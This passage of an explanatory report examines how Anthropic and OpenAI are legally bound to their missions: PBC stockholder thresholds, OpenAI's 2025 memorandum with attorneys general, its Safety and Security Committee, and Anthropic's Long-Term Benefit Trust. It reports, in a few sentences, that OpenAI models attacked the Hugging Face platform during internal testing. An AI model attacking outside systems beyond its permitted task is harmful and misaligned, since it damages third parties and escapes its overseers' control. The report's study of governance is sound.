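The two amounts are equal when V is $100 million, so the $2 million figure applies to every listed company worth more than that.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly 0.0002% of the company. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so a thousand people who each bought 25 shares for $2,075 would qualify. The required number of shares falls as the price rises, and it was below 18,000 when trading opened at $111.50 on the first day.

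Without the special rule for listed companies, the plaintiffs would have needed about $22 billion of stock, or 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, which were worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, presumably because it includes shares that employees and others may still acquire. Section 367 counts only outstanding shares.

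OpenAI's stockholders face the 2% rule because the company is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald, so 2% was worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each held far more than 2% after the recapitalisation, but the Foundation already controls the company, and Microsoft has a large financial stake in its growth. An employee with $2 million of shares could not bring the claim unless many other stockholders joined. OpenAI has already filed to go public, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). At the March valuation, a listing would cut the threshold by a factor of about 8,500, to $2 million, and that employee could then sue alone.

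Even the lower threshold is stricter than the rule for ordinary corporations. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually over harm done by its directors, and any compensation goes to the company. Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits in an ordinary corporation, as Open Casebook explains, so the owner of a single share can bring one. The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) applied the PBC threshold only to derivative suits, which left room to argue that a small stockholder could sue directly over the mission. The current text covers any "individual, derivative or any other type of action".

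### Why a suit would still be hard to win

Suppose a pension fund owns $5 million of Anthropic's shares and believes that the board released a model despite worrying test results. The fund easily meets the ownership threshold, but to bring a derivative suit it must also have owned shares when the board made the decision. Campaigners therefore can't buy shares afterwards in order to sue. The fund would also normally have to ask the board to bring the claim first, or persuade the court that the directors could not consider that request impartially.

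Enforcing a commitment also requires evidence. At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must give its stockholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and third-party certification is optional. A board could measure safety by the number of research papers the company publishes, then report success in a year when the company cut testing. Stockholders can also ask to inspect company records, but since 2025 Delaware law has largely limited these requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

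If the minutes show that the directors read the test results, heard from the safety staff and discussed delaying the release, the fund would almost certainly lose, even if the judge would have delayed it. The fund would have a better chance if the board had never seen the results, or if a director owned part of another business that stood to profit from the release.

The fund may also not want to win, because an order to withdraw a popular model could reduce the value of its $5 million holding. Parliaments and courts often give enforcement rights to people who have suffered a loss, because those people have a reason to sue. Delaware instead gave this right to stockholders, who may gain from the breach. A stockholder with a broad portfolio might still sue, since a catastrophe at one AI company could damage all its other investments, but that motive is less direct than a falling share price.

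Directors and stockholders can also change the purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 363 Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware has since dropped the special majorities required to become a PBC or stop being one. A board can now propose removing the public benefit, and a simple majority can approve it unless the certificate requires more. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, but the trust elects most of the directors, who would have to propose the change. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can itself be removed if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree.

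### Charities answer to the attorney general

A charity's beneficiaries may be too many or too scattered to enforce its purpose, so the state's attorney general does most of the enforcing and can demand documents and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused money. The attorney general doesn't need a minimum stake to act, and the charity's managers can't outvote the state. California's attorney general had these powers when OpenAI accepted the conditions in its MOU.

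In 1977, a California appeals court applied these rules strictly to the nonprofit corporation that owned Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles. The corporation had leased the hospital to a commercial operator and wanted to spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected, and the court held that a corporation founded to run a hospital could not abandon that purpose, however worthwhile the clinics might be. A PBC's directors could probably have defended a comparable change by showing only that they had considered it carefully and had no conflict of interest.

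Donors have much weaker rights. Under the traditional rule, someone who has completed a gift can't sue over its use unless the gift agreement reserved that right. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied this rule in 1997 to the Herzog Foundation, which had given the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical fields. The university used it for nursing students and then closed its nursing school. The foundation alleged that the money had gone into the university's general funds, but the court ruled that the foundation lacked standing to sue.

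Some states have relaxed the rule, especially for people who set up charitable trusts. In California, a charity's own directors can sue, and the attorney general can authorise a private person to do so. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, has tested these limits with a lawsuit.

The traditional rule protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the state attorney general. Attorneys general have few lawyers for the thousands of charities they supervise, and those who face re-election may hesitate to confront a large local employer. Attorneys general also have to suspect a breach before they know which documents to demand. But they don't profit when a charity neglects its purpose, whereas a PBC's stockholders may. Charitable status is also hard to give up. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit under state supervision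 made it difficult to curb its board's power in 2025.

### Binding rules or discretion

The Queen of Angels decision also shows a drawback of enforcement, since the clinics might have done more good than the hospital. AI companies have a better argument for discretion than hospitals do, because they know less about what they will face in ten years. In 2016 OpenAI told the tax authority that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. If a donor could have enforced that as a promise, a court might later have ordered the company to publish details of a model that helps attackers break into computer systems. The original promise would not be a good rule for today's models, even though dropping it also suited OpenAI commercially.

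When Anthropic designed its trust, it wanted to stop anyone from undoing the arrangement "while the stakes are high", but it also regarded the trust as an experiment that might need repair. It therefore allowed changes without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority of stockholders agreed, with the required majority rising over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, described this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the company's 2026 filing again included the aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trouble is that investors can also use such a provision to remove a restraint that costs them money, and the vote alone would not show whether they were doing that or correcting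 a design error.

Fried and Reiter worry instead that people who guard a mission without answering to anyone may do too much. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales by its licensee in Israel. Unilever responded by giving the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter view the 2023 attempt to dismiss Altman similarly, because it nearly destroyed OpenAI and left him with a board that kept only one of its original directors. They call Anthropic's supermajority provision a "kill switch", and think it lowers the risk that the trustees will damage the company but also makes them less able to resist investors.

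Two cases are not many to generalise from, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of them. Both cases involve people who had wide discretion and whom investors could not remove. A rule that requires outside tests before every release gives nobody that kind of discretion, so the two cases are a reason to be careful about appointing guardians but only weak evidence against narrow rules.

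The main argument for binding rules is that the people asking for discretion are the ones under pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether American companies would rethink their guardrails if Chinese competitors offered models that answer anything. If managers may drop a promise when the facts change, they also get to decide whether the facts have changed, and a rival's success can easily look like such a change. A promise that is hard to break also helps competitors, who can slow down with less fear that the company that made it will overtake them.

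A company can let a commitment change in response to new facts without leaving the decision to whoever benefits from it. Charity law does this through a doctrine called cy pres, under which a court can redirect a gift if its original purpose has become impossible or impractical. Similarly, an AI company could let its board replace the outside tests in its promise on biological weapons with better ones, provided that the board publishes its reasons 60 days in advance and an independent body agrees. If the tests had become obsolete, this would delay the company by two months at most. If the company only wanted to release a model before a competitor, it would have to justify the change to people who don't own its shares.

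## Does nonprofit control bind OpenAI to safety?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had a clear legal right to do this. It controlled the whole business and owed no duty to investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it put more than $13 billion into the for-profit arm by 2024, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* recounts. Yet Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

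### Why the board took Altman back

Two directors who had voted to remove Altman testified about their concerns in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the vote, said he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tasha McCauley said the board "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", Courthouse News reported. Because both had voted for the removal, their testimony is one side of a dispute. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the removal concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

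Other people could make the board's decision unworkable. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at around $86 billion. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Some investors explored a lawsuit. They would probably have struggled in court, because the for-profit arm's agreement ranked the mission above their returns, but they could refuse to put in more money.

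Although none of these groups could overrule the board, each could withdraw something OpenAI needed, and the board could not stop them. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of an organisation with hardly any staff, while the same researchers built the same systems at Microsoft without a nonprofit in control. It is hard to argue that this would have served the mission better.

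The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. According to OpenAI's summary of the law firm's review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board also gave the public almost no reasons for its decision, so potential supporters had little basis for defending it. An order to hold back one model for a month would threaten far fewer people's jobs and savings than the removal of a popular chief executive, and might well meet less resistance. But any director who later considered confronting management would remember what happened to McCauley, who resigned that same month after five years on the board, according to Piedmont Exedra.

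The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. That fits the outcome of the confrontation well, but the nonprofit's formal control still mattered because two state officials were able to object when OpenAI tried to remove it a year later.

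### How the attorneys general changed the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

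Accounts of the May 2025 reversal differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that its board had decided after "serious deliberation" and engagement with both attorneys general. Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, claims to have been one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation. In all three accounts, the attorneys general played a part in the decision. OpenAI's letter is the best evidence of this because the company had little reason to exaggerate their influence.

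Financial pressure worked against the board in 2023, but it gave the attorneys general leverage in 2025. If OpenAI did not restructure, its late-2024 funding would turn into debt, and a lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring for years. The attorneys general could therefore ask for conditions in return for letting the deal proceed. They lost much of that leverage when the recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025, which made the written terms more important.

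The table compares the three arrangements. It follows the comparison in the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups who oppose the restructuring.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business? | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
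| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit own? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | It has no separate right to |
| What can attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |

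The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The concern is reasonable, although the extra shares would belong to the nonprofit, not its directors.

The loss of control over AGI is more serious for anyone who took the original mission literally. Until the recapitalisation, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have built it and kept it off the market. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft, which helped to defeat the board in 2023, thus remained closely tied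 to the company.

### Mission before money, but only on safety

California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with conditions that match California's on nearly every point. Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

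That claim rests mainly on one clause. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and the MOU expressly rules out considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI had to put this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. If a model showed signs that it could help attackers shut down a power grid, the directors could not count lost sales as a reason to release it.

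Directors could still get around the rule in two ways. They could argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research, as OpenAI did throughout its restructuring. They could also classify a decision as commercial. The rule covers whatever the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the MOU doesn't otherwise define "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might fall outside it.

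The PBC must share the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. When Jennings announced her conditions, she described that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". An attorney general who went to court could rely on the certificate, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's Form 990 tax return no longer mentions safety.

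The PBC must also publish OpenAI's 2018 Charter as the principles it will follow. The Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) lists alongside similar declarations from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but noted that OpenAI would have to write it into the PBC's certificate to make it legally binding, which OpenAI has not done. It is easy to check whether the PBC has published its principles, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival is "safety-conscious" enough to deserve help.

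### Who appoints and removes the directors

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can the other shareholders. Under the PBC's certificate, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, as long as such votes remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

That threshold is hard to reach while the nonprofit keeps a large stake. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal with its 26%, the other shareholders need about 90% of their combined votes. They could not reach that without Microsoft, which held about 27% at the closing. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have diluted the nonprofit to 22.3%, in which case the others would need about 86%. Investors are unlikely to win such a vote soon, but each large share issue makes it slightly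 easier.

Certain changes also require the nonprofit's written approval, including any change to the PBC's stated mission, a sale of the company, or new shares that carry a vote on directors. These protections last only as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, and under the MOU, the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give up those shares.

The nonprofit's control therefore depends heavily on who sits on its board. At the recapitalisation, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the PBC's board, so the others would have to supervise themselves. The MOU required one more nonprofit-only director within a year, and annual training for directors who serve on both boards on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training,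 so the company helps to instruct the directors who are supposed to control it.

Overlapping boards can keep the nonprofit's directors better informed. McCauley complained that the directors lacked information in 2023, and a director who attends the PBC's meetings will learn far more about the business than a charity trustee who reads a quarterly summary. But that director must both want the PBC to succeed and be ready to stop it. Kolter's arrangement under the MOU is a better compromise. He can attend every PBC board and committee meeting as an observer and receives the directors' information without owing a duty to the company's investors. The attorneys general could have asked for the same terms for more directors.

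### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has what the MOU calls "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can demand extra precautions or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because management writes those thresholds. For example, the committee could hold back a model that scored just below the limit when staff tested it for help with biological weapons.

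The committee gets its authority from a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, and its approval right over the PBC comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI and the attorneys general have published neither document, although the MOU requires OpenAI to give Bonta the contract. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee reviews every major model, how long it has to decide, or what happens if management disagrees with it.

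The MOU also leaves unclear how early the committee can step in. The committee's oversight covers both development and deployment, but the only drastic measure the MOU names is halting a release. OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal testing, before any release. The phrase "mitigation measures" may be broad enough to let the committee stop a dangerous test or training run, but a director who wanted to stop one would be in a stronger position if the MOU explicitly included that power.

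Only the committee's chair has to be independent of the PBC. When OpenAI took management off the committee in September 2024, it named three other members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and all three sat on both boards two years later. If the committee decides by majority, they could outvote Kolter, the chair.

### What follows a breach

The attorney general gets advance notice of the changes most likely to weaken the structure. The nonprofit must notify him in writing at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. He has no right to veto the change, so if he objects he must go to court, and 21 days is a short time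 to prepare a case about a company this large. OpenAI must also tell him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, but the MOU doesn't specify how far in advance.

The MOU sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, gives no deadline for fixing one, and does not provide for restoring the old structure. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where the attorney general could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He also reserved all his other rights, including his ordinary powers over charities. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he could argue that a serious deception had removed the basis of the deal. But a court might be reluctant to take apart a company in which thousands of people had since bought shares.

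If the Safety and Security Committee ordered the PBC to hold back a model and the PBC released it anyway, the nonprofit could sue under its contract or remove the PBC's directors. If it did neither, the attorney general could step in, probably by suing the nonprofit, the only OpenAI entity that the MOU names as a party. By then the model might have been in use for weeks. The attorney general would also have to find out about the dispute first. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, but the MOU doesn't specifically require anyone to report that management ignored the Safety and Security Committee.

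The MOU has no end date, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. This makes it far more durable than a safety policy that the board can rewrite. But the attorney general is an elected official, and a later one could agree to end the MOU or lose interest in enforcing it. Members of the public have no stated right to enforce it, even though the nonprofit exists for their benefit.

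### An improvement, but on what?

The Not For Private Gain campaign opposed the restructuring and still maintains that it "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. These judgements are consistent because they use different baselines. The public gained a committee that can halt a release and two officials with specific promises to enforce, which improves on the December 2024 plan. But it lost two things it had under OpenAI's previous structure: the nonprofit's authority over everything outside safety and security, and the profits above the caps.

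The campaign thinks the new arrangement may be better than the old one in one respect. The attorneys general could always have investigated OpenAI's nonprofit, but now OpenAI must meet them regularly and publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. A missed report is much easier to prove than a general failure to put humanity first. Whether these requirements make up for the narrower scope of control depends on how much harm a company can do through decisions that nobody classifies as safety decisions. Lobbying, military contracts and the pace of hiring could all affect how safely AI develops, though pricing probably matters little.

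Other critics think the nonprofit has little real control over the company because nearly the same people oversee both, and add that nobody outside has seen it use that control against the company. The second claim needs qualifying, because the nonprofit briefly removed Altman in 2023. Kolter also testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

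Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has a real effect on OpenAI's decisions. He was speaking about his own committee, but he was under oath. His account also fits the idea that a small, specific demand is easier to enforce than the dismissal of a chief executive. The excerpt that Not For Private Gain quotes from the court transcript leaves out which models the committee delayed, when and for how long. The delays may have happened before the recapitalisation, so they can't show that the new structure works better than the old one. Waiting a week for more data is also a much smaller concession than shelving a finished product.

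### The first year

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, just over ten months after the recapitalisation. The table shows its verdict on the most important terms.

| Term | Verdict of Not For Private Gain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove PBC directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the certificate, but incidents such as the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on practice |
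| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | There is no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is an employee, but several others have business ties |
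| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| The PBC reports publicly on its progress each year | To be determined | The first report had not appeared |

These are an advocacy group's opinions, not legal findings, and the word "presumed" shows how little the campaign could check. Its evidence also varies in strength. The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but directors can make a bad decision even when they consider only the mission. Proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require meeting minutes or testimony showing that commercial interests influenced the decision.

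The evidence on staffing is stronger. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were for grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He had a point about research, since the company has the engineers and the models. But the attorneys general gave the nonprofit the job of checking that work, and a committee with no staff of its own has to rely on information from the people it supervises.

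Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, which settled one of the open items. While at OpenAI, he helped develop the main method of training chatbots from human feedback, and he later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. This experience would make him harder to mislead about a technical risk than almost any other candidate. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sat outside the PBC.

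The board's makeup supports that criticism, since nine directors with seats on both boards can outvote Christiano and Kolter on any question that goes to the full nonprofit board, including whether to remove a PBC director or give up the Class N shares. The site was less fair in writing that OpenAI had acted "at the last minute", because by its own count the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. It also suggested that OpenAI had wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack, which may be true but doesn't weaken Christiano's vote.

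The site's complaint about conflicts of interest is more substantial. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the MOU, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo personally held equity in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The site calls such deals self-dealing. Whether that allegation is fair depends on facts such as who negotiated the terms and whether the directors with a stake took part in the decision. Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two banks that are OpenAI customers. Under the MOU, the PBC's board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director. A board can therefore formally satisfy the independence clause while most of its members benefit from OpenAI's growth.

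The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and had since dismantled four safety teams. But one of the four, the mission alignment team, had the job of promoting the mission, and OpenAI says another, the preparedness team, still exists. The *Report Card* also states that the MOU obliges the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. The clause actually obliges the PBC to supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement between the two. This is arguably more damaging to the directors than the site's version, because they have the power to demand help if the committee lacks it.

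OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the Report Card, but it has responded to the underlying criticism in various other statements. After the Hugging Face attack, it announced that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's risks, with oversight from the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the committee must see. Bonta had sued the company over its testing practices two days before publication, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

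### Who decided the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, which gave the public a chance to see who makes such decisions. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In September, the company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that an essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI later described that month's pause in training and evaluation as a decision by the company that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

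These accounts present the decisions as the company's own. No public record appears to show that the Safety and Security Committee, rather than management, ordered any of these pauses or halted a release in 2026. The closest evidence is Kolter's testimony that he asked for delays, but the dates of those requests are unknown, and he testified before the summer's events.

The committee may still have influenced the pauses, either by pressing for them in private or because management expected it to object and acted first. A veto can influence a company for years without anybody using it. Executives also have a reason to announce a pause as their own decision, since it makes them look responsible. But the public record would be the same if the committee had done nothing.

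OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in its first annual report when the committee required precautions or delayed a model, what the committee knew about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and how many people work for it. The campaign also wants OpenAI to publish the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. Bonta can already request much of this information, but the MOU doesn't require him to make it public.

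## Does Anthropic's trust bind it to its purpose?

Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is mainly responsible for holding it to its purpose. The trustees could replace the chief executive or delay a model through the directors they elect, but no member of the public can make them use that power. In November 2026, the company's founders also gained a large block of votes.

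### A different kind of stockholder

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) had not been enough, because PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Its argument rested on externalities, the effects of a deal, good or bad, on people who took no part in it. For example, if a customer used Claude to help design an epidemic, the people who might die in it would have had no say in that customer's deal with Anthropic. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities and thought the law had not yet adapted to them. It therefore wanted most of its directors to be chosen by a body that would take outsiders' interests into account.

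Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust has an aim instead, and this one has the same aim as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' returns with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Humanity is not a beneficiary in the legal sense, so ordinary people cannot sue the trustees, just as they cannot sue the directors.

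The design called for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their successors. This keeps investors out of the selection, but a trustee who falls out with the other four could lose the position within a year.

The trust's power comes from special shares, called Class T, which at first let it elect only a minority of the board. The number of seats it could fill was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic phased the power in partly because it thought a young company often works best with few people to consult.

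Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure its leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign states, even if that meant reaching the market second. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business. They don't make the decisions about testing and security, but they choose most of the people who do. The company must also notify them before it takes certain steps that could significantly change the company.

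### Could stockholders switch it off?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who followed AI companies' safety commitments, published a post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not released the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers, and outsiders did not know how large a supermajority stockholders needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped draft the arrangement had also written that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough. Outsiders therefore couldn't rule out that a few big investors could abolish the trust as soon as it obstructed them.

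Stein-Perlman had not shown that the trust was powerless, so the "maybe" in his title was fair. He complained that Anthropic wanted credit for a safeguard that nobody outside the company could check.

Later documents answered part of this. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described the certificate of incorporation in force that October, before the share sale. The certificate gave stockholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trustees consented and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. From this, loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published. The trust also appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could matter just as much because it might oblige the trustees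 to appoint directors in certain ways.

The share sale revealed more about how the trust can be removed. NPR reported that removal takes all seven founders as well as a majority of voting shareholders. If so, investors such as Google and Amazon can't abolish the trust over the founders' objections, which rules out the most alarming possibility that Stein-Perlman's post left open. But removal would then require the consent of the founders, who also run the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

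His point about enforcement still stands. The 2026 structure divides votes among founders, employees, investors and trustees, and gives nobody else a way to make the trustees act.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on 18 November, the day its registration statement took effect. The table shows the five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights? |
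|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose; one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
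| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters | No |

The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. If all the other voting shares together have V votes, the founders' share has

(0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 × V

The founders therefore keep a majority of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that they could also sell much of their stock without losing this power, because their votes do not depend on their economic stake. By contrast, the 980 million shares in the public offering amount to roughly 7% of the company and carry about 4% of the general vote.

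Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before the new plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The 2023 design made the trustees a counterweight to ordinary stockholders, and the new plan adds a second controlling group made up largely of the company's own executives.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Even if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, voted together, they would need two more founders for a majority.

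Reports differ on whether the trust elects three directors or four. In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that the Class T directors would make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. The board has seven seats, so a majority means at least four. The Tech Portal also reported four on the first day of trading, and loops found the same number in the earlier certificate. The figure of three may be the number of filled seats, since Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October.

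thezvi, who read the October filing closely, called one of the majority seats "trickier" than the others. If the trustees need someone else's agreement to fill it, they can freely choose only three directors, and their majority depends on that person.

### If the trustees want a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees come to believe that the chief executive hid the results of a dangerous test from the board. They can't dismiss him themselves. As NDTV Profit explains, their authority works through the directors they elect, so they would have to proceed roughly like this:

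1. The trustees raise their concerns with the Class T directors. Directors have to use their own judgement about the company's interests, so the trustees can't simply order them to vote for a dismissal.
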